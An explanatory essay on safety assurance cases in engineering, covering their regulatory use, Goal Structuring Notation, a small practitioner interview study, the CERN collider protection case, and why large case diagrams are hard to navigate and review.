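# Large safety assurance cases: why they are hard to navigate and what tools do about it

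## What is a safety case, and why is it drawn as a diagram?

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The system can be a fighter aircraft, a railway signalling installation, a drug pump or a set of operating procedures. The people who build or run the system write the case, and others, often regulators or independent assessors, read it to decide whether the system may go into service. Many authors draw the argument as a diagram of boxes and arrows, which can run to hundreds of boxes for a real system. In interviews, practitioners have named navigating large cases as their top difficulty.

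The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will operate as intended in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and a security case is one about security.

A safety case argues that a system is *acceptably* safe, measured against some notion of tolerable risk, because engineers cannot make anything absolutely safe. The argument also applies only to a particular context of use, because nothing is safe regardless of what people do with it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) uses a house brick as an example.

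Tim Kelly, of the University of York, links the spread of safety cases in Europe to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries had safety standards, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Until then, regulators had relied mainly on prescriptive rules, such as construction codes, and an operator who met them could claim to be safe. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to argue that its system is safe.

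### Who asks for a safety case, and who judges it

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056, requires contractors to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety, though each contract can tailor the requirements. The evidence must be diverse so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument.

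Europe's rail signalling standard sets out a structured format for the safety case, according to iTeh Standards' summary of *EN 50129:2026* (2026). European rules make that standard compulsory for changes to the European Train Control System, as the consultancy Ricardo explains in *Safety Management*, and an Independent Safety Assessor examines the case. The Irish rail regulator, the CRR, requires a fixed list of sections in a project's safety case. If a section does not apply, the author must keep the heading and explain why.

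In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends but does not require a safety case for infusion pumps, which deliver fluids into patients at a controlled rate. The manufacturer should argue that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards: errors in delivery, the wrong therapy, contamination and physical injury. The FDA prescribes no format, but it asks manufacturers that use their own to add an executive summary so that FDA staff can navigate the case.

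Who does what varies by industry. In British defence, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) lays it out, the contractor often writes and maintains the case, with help from the ministry's project team and the eventual users. A member of the project team with delegated responsibility for safety owns it. Reviewers do not sign off the whole body of evidence. They sign a *safety case report*, which summarises the arguments and evidence at a particular milestone. Their signatures mean different things:

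- To *agree* the report is to accept that it fairly represents the current situation, as far as the signatory knows.
- To *endorse* it is to assert that it meets policy, procedure and good practice.
- To *authorise* it is to let it be issued and to accept responsibility.

The report may also conclude that the system is not safe enough, and the UK Ministry of Defence treats that as a valid outcome. The person accountable for operating the system then decides whether to use it.

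Each of these signatures rests on a judgement about whether the evidence and reasoning together are strong enough to support the conclusion. A reviewer cannot settle this the way a mathematician checks a proof, because safety arguments are generally inductive, meaning that the conclusion can be false even if every premise is true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group divides the review into steps. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then looks for structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, and then asks whether the argument is spelled out fully enough for a reader to follow.

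A reviewer has to find the argument before criticising it, and can then challenge it in two ways. One is to produce contrary evidence, such as an incident report about a failure that has supposedly never occurred. The other is to accept the facts but show that the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For example, a car travelling at 80 mph may not be breaking the speed limit, because it could be on a private road. The reviewer also has to check that the cited documents exist and support the claims.

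### Reading a small diagram

Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. A GSN diagram consists of *nodes*, each a shape with an identifier and a short text, and of arrows between them. Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, illustrate the notation with nine nodes about a lithium polymer battery system. Written out as an outline, their diagram looks like this:

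- G1, goal: failures of the battery system are acceptably tolerated
  - *in context of* C1, context: failure modes and effects analysis of the battery system
  - *supported by* S1, strategy: argument over the identified failure modes
    - *in context of* J1, justification: the different failure modes characterise the set of failures
    - *supported by* G2, goal: short circuits are eliminated
      - *supported by* E1, evidence: short circuit analysis
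    - *supported by* G3, goal: thermal runaway is acceptably mitigated (undeveloped)
  - *supported by* S2, strategy: argument of redundancy (undeveloped)
    - *in context of* A1, assumption: the spare battery system fails independently of the primary one

A *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim that is either true or false. G1 is the top claim, and everything else in the diagram is there because of it. The *context* node C1 specifies which failures G1 covers by referring to a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic list of the ways a system can fail and the consequences of each.

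A *strategy*, a parallelogram, describes how the claims below it support the claim above. S1 goes through the failure modes one at a time. The *justification* J1, an oval with a letter J, gives the authors' reason for dividing up the problem that way. Two failure modes follow, each with its own goal. For short circuits there is a finished piece of work to cite, and the *evidence* node E1 refers to it. (The GSN standard calls this node a *solution* and gives it a circle.)

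S2 relies instead on the system having a spare battery. The spare helps only if it does not fail along with the primary, and this condition is recorded as *assumption* A1, drawn as an oval with a letter A. An assumption in GSN is a statement that is deliberately left without support. If one fault could disable both batteries, the redundancy argument would no longer hold, however good each battery was.

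A hollow diamond under a node marks it as undeveloped, and here both G3 and S2 have one. The argument about short circuits is finished, but the ones about thermal runaway and redundancy are still to be written. Under the rules of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a goal with two strategies beneath it needs both, so S2 is not a fallback that could support G1 by itself. Because both strategies are needed and parts of the argument are missing, the diagram does not yet justify accepting G1.

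A *supported by* link, drawn as an arrow with a solid head, runs from a claim to the reasoning, sub-claims or evidence that should make a reader believe it. An *in context of* link, drawn with a hollow head, attaches a context, assumption or justification. C1 contains no information about whether the battery system tolerates its failures, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence for G1. Authors mix up the two kinds of link, and the working group lists this among its common errors. Its example is a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine into a larger one) attached as context to a claim about failure rates when it should be the evidence.

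Context and assumptions apply to the node they are attached to and the whole argument below it, whereas a justification applies only to its own node. One node can support several others, but the links must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

The other well-known notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the British firm Adelard developed. It has three main elements, while GSN has six. The FDA uses the same three terms in its infusion pump guidance. In that guidance, a claim is a statement about a property of the system, evidence is information such as test data or expert opinion, and an argument links the two and explains why the evidence is adequate.

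An argument in that sense contains more than a GSN strategy. The GSN working group wants authors to be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic of the claims. In the FDA's scheme, the argument contains the reasoning and can also include assumptions. An author who redrew the battery example in the FDA's scheme would keep the three claims and the one item of evidence, and could move the content of J1 and A1 into the text of the arguments.

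### The diagram as an index

Those nine nodes show very little of the battery system's safety case. C1 only names the failure analysis, and an author would link it to the detailed report, which is a separate document. Denney and Pai intend nodes in general to summarize material and point to it, and they describe the whole diagram as a "visual index" into the reasoning and evidence.

The GSN wording rules also encourage authors to keep claims separate. A goal holds one claim in one sentence. An evidence node makes no claim. It is a noun phrase, such as "Fault Tree Analysis", and may include a note of where to find the evidence. It can also point to part of a document. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives an example that cites one fault tree analysis twice, once for its conclusions about a failure rate and once for its introduction, which supports a claim that the analysts followed a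 company standard. The working group uses the term "essay in the box" for packing several claims into a single node, which leaves no way to support them separately.

The diagram is one part of the safety case and covers only some of the rest. Denney and Pai observe that authors typically construct an explicit argument only for the key parts, and that the remainder is contextual material such as the hazard analysis and risk assessment. A tidy diagram also does not improve the underlying documents, and the working group says plainly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

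### What was wrong with plain text

A safety case used to be a single document, meant to be read from front to back, that summarised and linked results from many others. In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid report that when they read such cases from the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries, they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference them before they could "pull out" the structure. They often found a convincing argument, but only after doing this work themselves.

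Wilson and colleagues separate a safety case's high-level argument from its supporting evidence. An engineer might argue that a design with two parallel lanes is safe enough so long as the lanes fail independently. The evidence would be reliability calculations for the hardware and an analysis of failures that could affect both lanes. In a long document, the volume of such analysis can make it hard to find the sentence that explains its purpose. Some of the reasoning was never written down, because it was in the heads of a few key people on the project. In Wilson and colleagues' experience, the cases were usually sound, if not obviously compelling, and the greater danger was that somebody would introduce a flaw later while changing a case whose structure was unclear.

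Kelly quotes a passage about hazards associated with warnings, taken from a real industrial safety case, to show how prose can obscure a safety argument. Within two sentences, it refers the reader to a section of one document for some assumptions and to a numbered hazard in another, then mentions operating limits that will have to be introduced while more data is gathered. It is very hard to tell what the passage claims, or on what grounds. Kelly also gives a short, clear passage about physical barriers and a protection system, with a reference for each, so he accepts that prose can work. But he argues that not all engineers write well, that cross-references interrupt the text even when they do, and, most importantly, that the people involved can each understand the same argument differently.

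Reviewers still face this problem. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wrote in 2021 that reviewers too often have to perform "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument. Its method for converting a textual case into GSN is to mark each claim, assumption and item of evidence with coloured highlighter, trace the links between them, and then draw the result. The York researchers had been doing much the same by hand.

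By 2003, engineers had used GSN for the Eurofighter's avionics, Rolls-Royce Trent engine controls and London Underground's Jubilee Line extension, among others. Kelly reports that companies adopting it found that everyone involved understood the safety argument better and reached agreement sooner. But he helped develop the notation and gives no figures for either benefit.

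## What do practitioners say about working with large safety cases?

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed people who build, analyse and assess safety-critical software about the benefits and difficulties of safety cases for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* Most of the responses were favourable, but participants rated navigating and comprehending large cases as the most important difficulty. The paper is four pages long and based on nine interviews, so it is important to distinguish the participants' statements from the researchers' own.

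### Nine interviews and a survey

The researchers invited 39 practitioners and six academics who had worked closely with industry and built industrial safety cases. They found them through personal contacts and among industrial attendees at software safety conferences and workshops. Nine of the 45 agreed to take part.

| Participant | Job | Years in safety-critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Senior software engineer | 8 |
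| P2 | Chief technology officer (software development) | 25 |
| P3 | Safety specialist | 15 |
| P4 | Functional safety specialist | 25 |
| P5 | Safety technology researcher | 6 |
| P6 | Senior systems engineer, certifying agency | 23 |
| P7 | Software engineer, certifying agency | 10 |
| P8 | Project specialist, university | 17 |
| P9 | Scientist, university | 6 |

P6 and P7 assess systems for a US federal agency. The group's fields included cars, railways, medical devices and aviation.

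Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered the participant's experience, the benefits and difficulties of safety cases, and ways of dealing with those difficulties. Two researchers read the transcripts and drew up a list of recurring themes. A third, who had not helped to write the list, then applied it to the same interviews.

Cheng and colleagues compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two readers agree on 90% of their decisions and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.75. They dropped every theme that scored below 0.6. The remaining themes averaged 0.83, which is high, partly because the lowest-scoring themes had been removed. This means that different readers found the same themes in the transcripts, but it doesn't show whether the nine participants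 were typical of their industries.

In a follow-up survey, the participants rated the importance of each benefit and challenge from the interviews on a scale of 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

### What the participants valued

| Benefit | Participants who raised it | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| Framing how a team thinks about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
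| Filling the gap for new systems | 2 | 3.71 |
| Easy to engage with | 4 | 3.14 |

P6, one of the assessors, described the safety case as a way for a manufacturer to explain a design to somebody who knows nothing about it. It also helps the assessor say more precisely where a problem lies and makes it easier for the manufacturer to understand what the regulator is looking for.

P4 valued writing a safety case more than reading one. In P4's experience, documenting an argument exposes its assumptions, and the author then has to ask whether there is any evidence for them. P9 said that a safety case gives manufacturers some way to demonstrate that a novel product is safe when regulators have not yet written rules for it.

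Four participants said that the diagrams are easy to understand, but this benefit received the lowest rating of the four.

### The seven challenges, in order

Cheng and colleagues grouped the difficulties into seven types. Every one received an average rating above 3. From the most important to the least, they were:

1. Scalability. Large cases are hard to navigate and comprehend, especially as diagrams, and limited tool support makes this worse.
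2. Managing change. A change to the software, particularly to its requirements, can require a change to the safety case, and there is no effective mechanism for handling this.
3. Special skills. Most people can read the notation, but building a convincing argument takes considerable experience. Companies in sensitive fields share few real examples that a beginner could learn from.
4. Complexity of the system. Many safety-critical systems are interconnected, and experts from several disciplines have to work together to argue that they are safe.
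5. Uncertainty, trust and confidence. Safety always involves some doubt, and authors find it hard to capture this in the argument.
6. Too much flexibility. Manufacturers construct their own arguments, so they can overlook or omit something, whether from confirmation bias or from a conflict of interest.
7. Incomplete information. Flawed requirements, thin test coverage and missing links between software documents leave authors without accurate material.

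The first two overlap in practice. An engineer who changes a requirement has to find every claim that depends on it, which is harder in a large case.

Cheng and colleagues trace the challenges mostly to a lack of tool support, poor integration of safety case work into software development, and a shortage of experienced people. Better tools would help with some of these challenges much more than others. A tool that made a 500-node diagram easy to read would not supply a missing test or teach anyone to construct an argument.

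Participants said that limited tool support made the problem of size worse. Cheng and colleagues name two commercial products, Adelard's ASCE and GessNet's TurboAC, and write that current tools either lack effective features for handling scale or serve a narrow field with limited adoption. This is the researchers' own summary. They quote no participant on either product, describe no test of either, and do not say which criticism applies to which product. Their summary is reasonable evidence that informed people in 2018 found the available tools inadequate, but it does not evaluate ASCE or TurboAC.

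The account of scalability also lacks other details. Cheng and colleagues report how many people raised each benefit and quote some of them, but do neither for the challenges. So it is unclear whether most of the nine had struggled with a large case themselves, or whether a few had and the others agreed in the survey that the problem was important. Cheng and colleagues also don't define "large" by a number of nodes or pages.

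### Why easy diagrams become hard to navigate

The participants praised the diagrams as easy to understand, but put the difficulty of large diagrams at the top of their list. The quotations suggest that they were talking about different tasks, although the two views could also have come from different people, since Cheng and colleagues do not identify who complained about size.

P7 said that the graphs are easy to understand "from a high level" and give an overview. P4 was talking about the notation, particularly how few symbols GSN has. Neither remark concerns following one claim through hundreds of nodes to its evidence. The battery diagram described earlier has nine nodes, so a reader who has learned the shapes can take in the whole argument at once. In a case fifty times that size, the shapes are no harder to recognise, but the reader sees only a small part of the argument at a time and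 has to remember the rest.

P4 liked GSN but avoided the problem by keeping diagrams small, using the notation "in small amounts" surrounded by text and tables. The text introduces the subject, and a diagram then sets out the overall argument. When P4 comes back to the document, the text and tables explain why the diagram is there and what it is meant to justify. Five of the nine participants discussed combining diagrams with text and tables this way.

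This partly returns to the documents that GSN's developers wanted to improve on. But Kelly objected to prose that obscures the structure of an argument, and P4 still uses the diagram to show that structure. The drawback is that an author who changes the argument may have to edit the diagram, the text and the tables to keep them consistent.

P4's habit is also closer to ordinary industrial practice than an entirely graphical case, since engineers have more often structured their safety evidence in text than in graphical notations. A company that works this way may never have to navigate an enormous diagram, but it can still end up with the kind of long document that Wilson and colleagues had to annotate before they could follow it.

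### What else the participants recommended

Seven participants advised starting the safety case early and updating it as the software develops. P3 had done this for an aerospace system, beginning at the concept phase and tracing each item from the concept and specifications to the test cases and test reports. P8 thought that building the case should also influence the design. This advice mainly addresses the problems of change and missing information. It also lets the team get to know the argument as it grows, although the finished case is no smaller.

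Seven practitioners also wanted a stronger safety analysis involving more kinds of people. P1 recommended that a diverse team, including people who are not software developers, discuss the case until they agree. That makes readability more important, because some of the team will not know the software well.

Six participants stressed direct, clearly divided arguments. P7 wanted to see the claim, the argument and the evidence come together, with the claims logically divided. P2 tried to split safety concerns "orthogonally", so that they overlapped as little as possible. If this works, a reviewer can work through one concern without constantly consulting the others. Four participants wanted the safety community to share more examples, standards and guidelines. P4 had found argument patterns (reusable templates for parts of an argument) very helpful.

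Six thought it worth looking for tools to help with handling size and with change impact analysis, which means working out which parts of a case a change may invalidate, despite the limitations of the available products. Three had used tools their own organisations had developed. Cheng and colleagues do not describe those tools, so it is unclear whether they handled large cases any better than the commercial ones.

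The two assessors gave the most encouraging evidence about commercial tools. They had noticed manufacturers starting to submit cases built with these tools, and said the cases were usually easier to review. Their view is useful because they have to read other people's cases. But it is a general impression, without review times or error counts, and a manufacturer that buys a dedicated tool may also take more care over its argument. Nor does it contradict the complaint about scale, since a tool can produce something much easier to review than an ordinary document and still work badly with several hundred nodes.

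### How much nine people can establish

Cheng and colleagues do not state how many participants completed the survey, but it was probably seven. The average of seven whole-number ratings must be a multiple of one seventh, and all four published averages for the benefit ratings fit (27/7 rounds to 3.86, 26/7 to 3.71 and 22/7 to 3.14). No other number of respondents up to nine could produce all of these figures. This estimate assumes that everyone who returned the survey rated every benefit.

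If that is right, one person changing one rating by one point would move an average by 0.14, which is exactly the difference between the second and third benefits in the table. The order of the challenges could change just as easily. Cheng and colleagues plot each challenge's average and standard deviation and note that the ratings varied, but they report no statistical test of the differences, so scalability's first place is uncertain.

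Recruiting through software safety conferences and personal contacts also probably favoured people who take more interest in safety cases than the average engineer. A company that tried the technique and gave up would be unlikely to appear in the sample. Two of the nine participants worked for a certifying agency and two for a university. The fields that Cheng and colleagues list do not include defence or nuclear power, which also use safety cases.

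Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the small sample but argue that the elements common to the participants' accounts are representative, because the participants covered a wide range of fields and roles. This variety makes it less likely that the difficulty with large cases is peculiar to one company or regulator, but it can't show how common the difficulty is or how much time practitioners lose to it. The interviews took place in 2018 or earlier, so they are evidence about the tools of that period.

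### Later evidence from cars and a particle accelerator

Practitioners working on car security reported somewhat different problems. In *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), a thesis on cases that argue a vehicle is secure, most participants named traceability and change analysis as main challenges. Traceability is the ability to follow links between items such as a requirement, the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. Other major challenges were finding people with the right skills, defining their roles, acquiring suitable tools, and fitting those tools into the company's existing tool chain.

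These answers match the second and third challenges in Cheng and colleagues' list better than the first. This may be partly because the thesis was about what car makers need in order to use security cases at all, and people can have trouble navigating a large case only after their company has built one. Still, the thesis is a reason to doubt that navigation would be the top challenge in every industry.

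Companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, so outsiders seldom see how practitioners work on large ones. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes building a public case for the system that extracts particle beams from CERN's Large Hadron Collider before they can damage the machine. The case has 506 nodes, which engineers at Critical Systems Labs, the Canadian firm that led the work, regard as medium-sized.

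Three of the firm's engineers and a doctoral student wrote the case from public documents, using a web-based tool called Socrates. They used a notation called eliminative argumentation, which extends GSN with *defeaters*, nodes that each contain a reason to doubt part of the argument. The work took 91.9 working days, including time spent studying the system. They made 2,543 additions, edits and deletions, about five for every node in the final case.

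Each author took one of the four main subsystems and wrote its branch of the argument. That made the work manageable, but the subsystems depend on one another. One claim was that the equipment for disposing of a beam would safely absorb it. This holds only if the particles in the beam have the usual density, which that equipment does not control. The evidence for the density was in another author's branch, on beam monitoring. Because knowledge of the case was spread across several people, the team met for two hours twice a week to look for such connections, and ended up with six explicit cross-references between branches.

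The authors also used different words for the same thing. In early drafts, "signal", "communicate" and "provide" could all describe one subsystem passing information to another. Reviewers could not tell whether the differences were deliberate, so they might find the right node and still be unsure what it claimed. The team agreed on common terms and rewrote the case to use them. The developers of Socrates later added a glossary feature.

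Five more engineers reviewed the case internally over two weeks, and then three senior CERN experts examined it. Viger and colleagues first explained the purpose of the study to the experts and presented the argument in detail. They then gave the experts editing access to the diagram and a separate list of all 105 defeaters, sorted by how well the public documents dealt with each one.

The experts made 20 technical and editorial comments on the case itself. They turned three claims into defeaters and added one new defeater. Their review of the list also led to 27 defeaters being reclassified, often because they knew of further documents or safeguards. So experts can review a case of about 500 nodes and find things to correct. But Viger and colleagues aimed to measure the effort of building the case and the value of the doubts it raised, and did not test how easily the reviewers found their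 way around it. The CERN experts also knew the machine already and had guidance from the people who built the case, so an assessor new to both the system and the argument would have a harder job.

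## How large do safety cases get, and why does size make them hard to review?

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so figures for their size are scattered and some are second-hand. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) repeats a figure from an earlier paper on an air traffic control system. *Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012) gives what it calls an anecdotal range for North Sea production platforms. Denney and Pai mention two aviation cases, and Viger and colleagues list seven industrial cases that the engineers Diemert and Joyce had described earlier.

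| Safety case | Size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control system | over 500 pages, citing nearly 400 documents | Yu and colleagues |
| Medium-sized North Sea platform | 490 to 660 pages | Denney and Whiteside |
| Airport surface surveillance, preliminary case | about 200 pages | Denney and Pai |
| NASA unmanned aircraft, one slice of the case | over 500 nodes | Denney and Pai |
| Four car systems | 149, 257, 484 and 513 nodes | Viger and colleagues |
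| Two railway systems | 40 and 95 nodes | Viger and colleagues |
| Industrial control system | 14 nodes | Viger and colleagues |

Page counts can't be converted into node counts, because a page count includes material around the argument, such as hazard analyses, while a node count covers only the argument. Both aviation cases were unfinished. Denney and Pai say a safety case grows through four versions, from a preliminary one about the concept to an operational one for the system in service. The 200 pages belong to a preliminary case and the 500 nodes to one end-to-end slice of an intermediate case, so the complete cases would presumably be bigger.

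Software can also produce more argument than people can read. For one aircraft's safety case, a NASA tool called AutoCert generated a detailed proof that the autopilot controls the ailerons correctly. Denney and Whiteside found the proof unreadable until they reorganised it.

### The CERN case

Critical Systems Labs wrote the best-documented case of this size, for the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system. The collider sends two particle beams in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring, and about 4,000 monitors detect escaping particles. After a failure, the protection system must divert the beams from the ring into a large graphite block within 400 millionths of a second.

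The case has about 500 nodes, even though it covers only one of the two main hazards and simplifies the system. Its top claim is that the protection system protects against damage from potential beam losses. It omits the hazard of a magnet suddenly ceasing to superconduct. It also treats the protection system as four main components, although about 200 connections feed the component that decides whether to extract the beams.

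Millet, Diemert and colleagues, in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, count 509 nodes, and Viger and colleagues count 506. Neither group explains the difference, but both count 146 claims and 105 defeaters, so it must lie in the other types of node. In the later count, these are:

- 70 items of evidence
- 32 strategies
- 29 inference rules, which do the job of justifications in GSN
- 26 context nodes and one assumption
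- 97 nodes with the labels "complete", "undeveloped" or "residual"

A GSN author would mark an undeveloped claim with a diamond instead of adding a node, so the same argument would have fewer nodes in GSN. Even node counts are therefore only roughly comparable between notations.

The firm's engineers call the case medium-sized, but only one of the seven earlier cases in the table is larger, and only by a few nodes. They are presumably comparing it with larger, unpublished cases.

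The project took about three months. The authors spent two weeks collecting and studying documents and about seven weeks writing before the internal review. Two junior engineers booked 28 days each, a senior engineer booked 31.4, and a second senior engineer booked 4.5 for review, verification and validation, for a total of 91.9 days. Since this breakdown covers only four people, it apparently leaves out the five internal reviewers and the three experts from CERN. The total is therefore a good measure of the effort spent writing the case, but not of the effort spent reviewing it.

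Viger and colleagues call the effort negligible compared with the ten years and roughly $4.4 billion it took to build the collider. They attribute about $200 million of that cost to machine protection. But they were documenting a finished machine, so the comparison leaves out the repeated revisions engineers have to make when they write a case while the design is still changing.

### Did the CERN case find real problems?

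Viger and colleagues judged the case by its defeaters, 102 of which they had classed as relevant to the machine's safety, out of 105. The CERN experts agreed about all 102, giving a precision of 102/102, or 1. The experts also identified six relevant doubts that the authors had missed: two the authors had dismissed as irrelevant, three they had written as claims, and one new doubt. Recall, the share of all relevant doubts that the authors had found, is therefore 102/108, or 0.94.

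The recall figure depends on the experts noticing what was missing. They compared the argument with existing assessments of the machine, but they worked from the authors' finished diagram and list instead of first writing their own list. So a danger that both groups overlooked does not count as a miss. Viger and colleagues also expect lower scores for systems that are less mature or less well documented than this one.

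Ten of the confirmed doubts concerned risks that the public documents did not deal with in detail. Millet and colleagues go further and write that ten defeaters "expose unmitigated risks" in the system, but they worked only from public documents, and CERN may have dealt with some of these risks elsewhere.

### What the authors learned from Socrates

Millet and colleagues also describe building the case in Socrates, a tool that Critical Systems Labs develops. Their paper is therefore partly a company's account of its own product, though it reports some shortcomings.

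Socrates stores the argument as data and draws the diagram from it, so the authors didn't have to arrange boxes by hand. They could collapse and expand branches or search for a particular part of the argument, which became more useful as the case grew. Clicking on an evidence node opened the document behind it. This helped with one of the main challenges, which had been matching parts of the argument to details in the documentation.

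The team, spread over two continents and four time zones, could edit the case simultaneously and discuss a node in comments attached to it. They often went back to earlier versions. Automatic checks caught basic structural errors, which helped because most of the team had never built a large case in this notation. Socrates also plotted the number of nodes of each type over time. The team used the rate at which they were adding defeaters to judge when they understood the machine well enough to ask the CERN experts probing questions.

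They lacked a way to see the effects of a change. An edit to one branch sometimes required the same edit in other branches with a similar structure, and Socrates offered only search and links for finding them. The authors think better support would have saved effort, especially late in the project.

These lessons are about writing a large case. Millet and colleagues did not measure navigation either. They did not check whether collapsing branches led anyone to overlook something, and they had no comparison team working without the tool.

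### How quickly a diagram grows

An ordinary-looking argument can reach several hundred nodes. If an author divides the top claim into three sub-claims, and keeps dividing each claim into three until there are six levels, the levels contain 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 claims, or 364 altogether. Each claim above the bottom level has a strategy, which adds 121 nodes, and each claim at the bottom has an item of evidence, which adds 243 more, for a total of 728.

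An argument of this shape with *L* levels of claims has 3^*L* − 1 nodes. A path from one item of evidence up to the top claim has only 2*L* nodes: one claim per level, a strategy between each pair of adjacent levels, and the evidence itself.

| Levels of claims | Nodes in the diagram | Pages, at 25 nodes each | Nodes on one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 728 | 30 | 12 |
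| 7 | 2,186 | 88 | 14 |

Adding a seventh level roughly triples the diagram, from 728 nodes to 2,186, but adds only two nodes to each path. Someone who wants to know the reasons for one claim therefore has little to read once they find it, but a reviewer who has to accept or reject the whole case must deal with every node.

The example assumes that every divided claim has exactly three sub-claims and one strategy, that every bottom claim has one item of evidence, and that no two branches share a node. It leaves out context nodes, assumptions, justifications and defeaters, which would all make the diagram larger. The figure of 25 nodes per printed page is a guess at how many would be legible. Real arguments are less regular. The CERN case has about two claims for each item of evidence and fewer than one strategy for every four claims, and about a fifth of its nodes are defeaters.

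Thirty pages is also a minimum, because it assumes that every page is full. A readable page has to show a connected piece of the argument, which may not fill the page. One workable layout puts the first three levels of claims on the opening page, then gives each of the nine third-level claims a page that continues down to the fifth level. The remaining claims and evidence fit on 27 more pages if each page takes three fifth-level claims and everything below them, which brings the total to 37 pages.

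This layout takes up 37 pages. Ninety claims appear twice, once where a branch stops on one page and again where it continues on another. A path from evidence to the top claim crosses only three pages, but two claims that depend on each other can be more than 30 pages apart.

### Where size gets in a reviewer's way

The reviewer of a 728-node case has the same tasks as the reviewer of the nine-node battery diagram: understand the argument, check its structure, ask whether it is complete, and try to defeat it. Size affects some of these tasks more than others.

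Checking the notation is the part of a review that size affects least. A reviewer can usually tell from a node and its neighbours whether a claim lacks support or an arrow is the wrong kind. The work grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and software can do some of it. Circular support is one exception, because a loop can run through many pages.

Yu and colleagues, drawing on the GSN standard and earlier work by Kelly, point out that having to extract an argument from hundreds of pages can lead to superficial reviews, in which reviewers comment on the presentation and neglect the structure and content. Safety case authors add to the difficulty when they assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do and leave out steps that seem obvious. Most reviewers know much less about the system and cannot easily fill in those steps.

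#### Context from distant nodes

A reader may also need information from several pages back to interpret a claim. C. Michael Holloway of NASA gives a small example in *Safety Case Notations*, where he rewrites a GSN diagram about a control system in five text formats, one of which borrows the nested brackets of the programming language LISP. In that format, a context at the start of a bracket applies to everything inside it.

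One claim in the example is that the developers built the primary protection system to integrity level 4, a grade of rigour for developing software. Three contexts apply to this claim: a definition of "acceptably safe", a list of hazards, and guidelines on which hazards call for which level. A reader can check that the developers reached level 4 from the claim and its evidence alone, but needs the hazard list and the guidelines to check that level 4 was high enough.

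In Holloway's example, the context and assumptions that apply to an item of evidence are all on one page. In the 728-node argument, each item of evidence has 11 nodes above it, and context or assumptions attached to any of those nodes can apply to the evidence. If each of the six claims among them had one assumption, a reviewer would have to remember six assumptions, most of them from earlier pages. One false assumption at the top could undermine all 243 items of evidence.

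#### Links between branches

The example has no links between branches, but parts of real systems depend on one another. The 243 bottom-level claims form 29,403 possible pairs, and a seventh level would raise this to 265,356. No reviewer would compare them all, so reviewers need some idea of where to look for dependencies.

The CERN authors found their six cross-references by following up doubts, with help from colleagues who knew the other subsystems. All six were beneath defeaters. Four answered the defeater directly, and two supported a claim one level further down. An outside reviewer working alone would not have that help. No one knows how many dependencies the authors missed.

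#### Evidence in other documents

An evidence node normally just references the evidence, so a reviewer has to leave the diagram to judge that evidence. According to *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on building safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, evaluating a case typically means tracing, finding, reviewing and validating the engineering documents behind it. The paper also cites earlier research in which practitioners managed the completeness of evidence mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of how the pieces of evidence were connected.

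A reviewer who spent half an hour on each of the air traffic control case's 400 documents would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, before considering how the documents fit together. A case with fewer documents can still be hard to review. The CERN case draws on eight papers and four technical reports but has 70 evidence nodes, so many nodes must point to the same documents, and the reviewer has to find the relevant passage each time.

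#### What is missing

Omissions may be the most serious problem, because a hazard that the authors forgot has no node for a reviewer to inspect. The argument in Holloway's example covers "all identified hazards", namely H1, H2 and H3. If the separate hazard analysis also listed an H4, the diagram would still look complete and every node in it could be true. A reviewer would find the gap only by comparing the hazards in the diagram with those in the analysis.

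That comparison takes a minute with three hazards, but it is easy to make a mistake with 80 spread over 30 pages under slightly different names. If the hazard analysis itself omits H4, comparing it with the diagram will not help, and the reviewer has to know enough about the system to think of the missing hazard. This is how the CERN experts made their one wholly new addition, a doubt about whether the monitoring system might process the beam's energy incorrectly, which concerned a part of the argument the authors had not explored.

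### Would text be easier to read?

GSN's developers introduced diagrams because they found prose arguments hard to follow. Holloway argues that whether prose is hard to follow depends on the reader. He prefers words to pictures and expects people like him to find GSN confusing, or at least unappealing. The clearest safety case he and his colleagues examined in earlier work was in prose.

His five alternatives keep the same argument but make its structure explicit to different degrees: ordinary prose, prose with labels such as "claim" and "evidence", an indented outline, a two-column layout like a school geometry proof, and the LISP format. He did not test them on readers. In 2008 he wrote that apparently nobody had run an adequate experiment to compare notations for safety arguments, probably because one is so hard to design.

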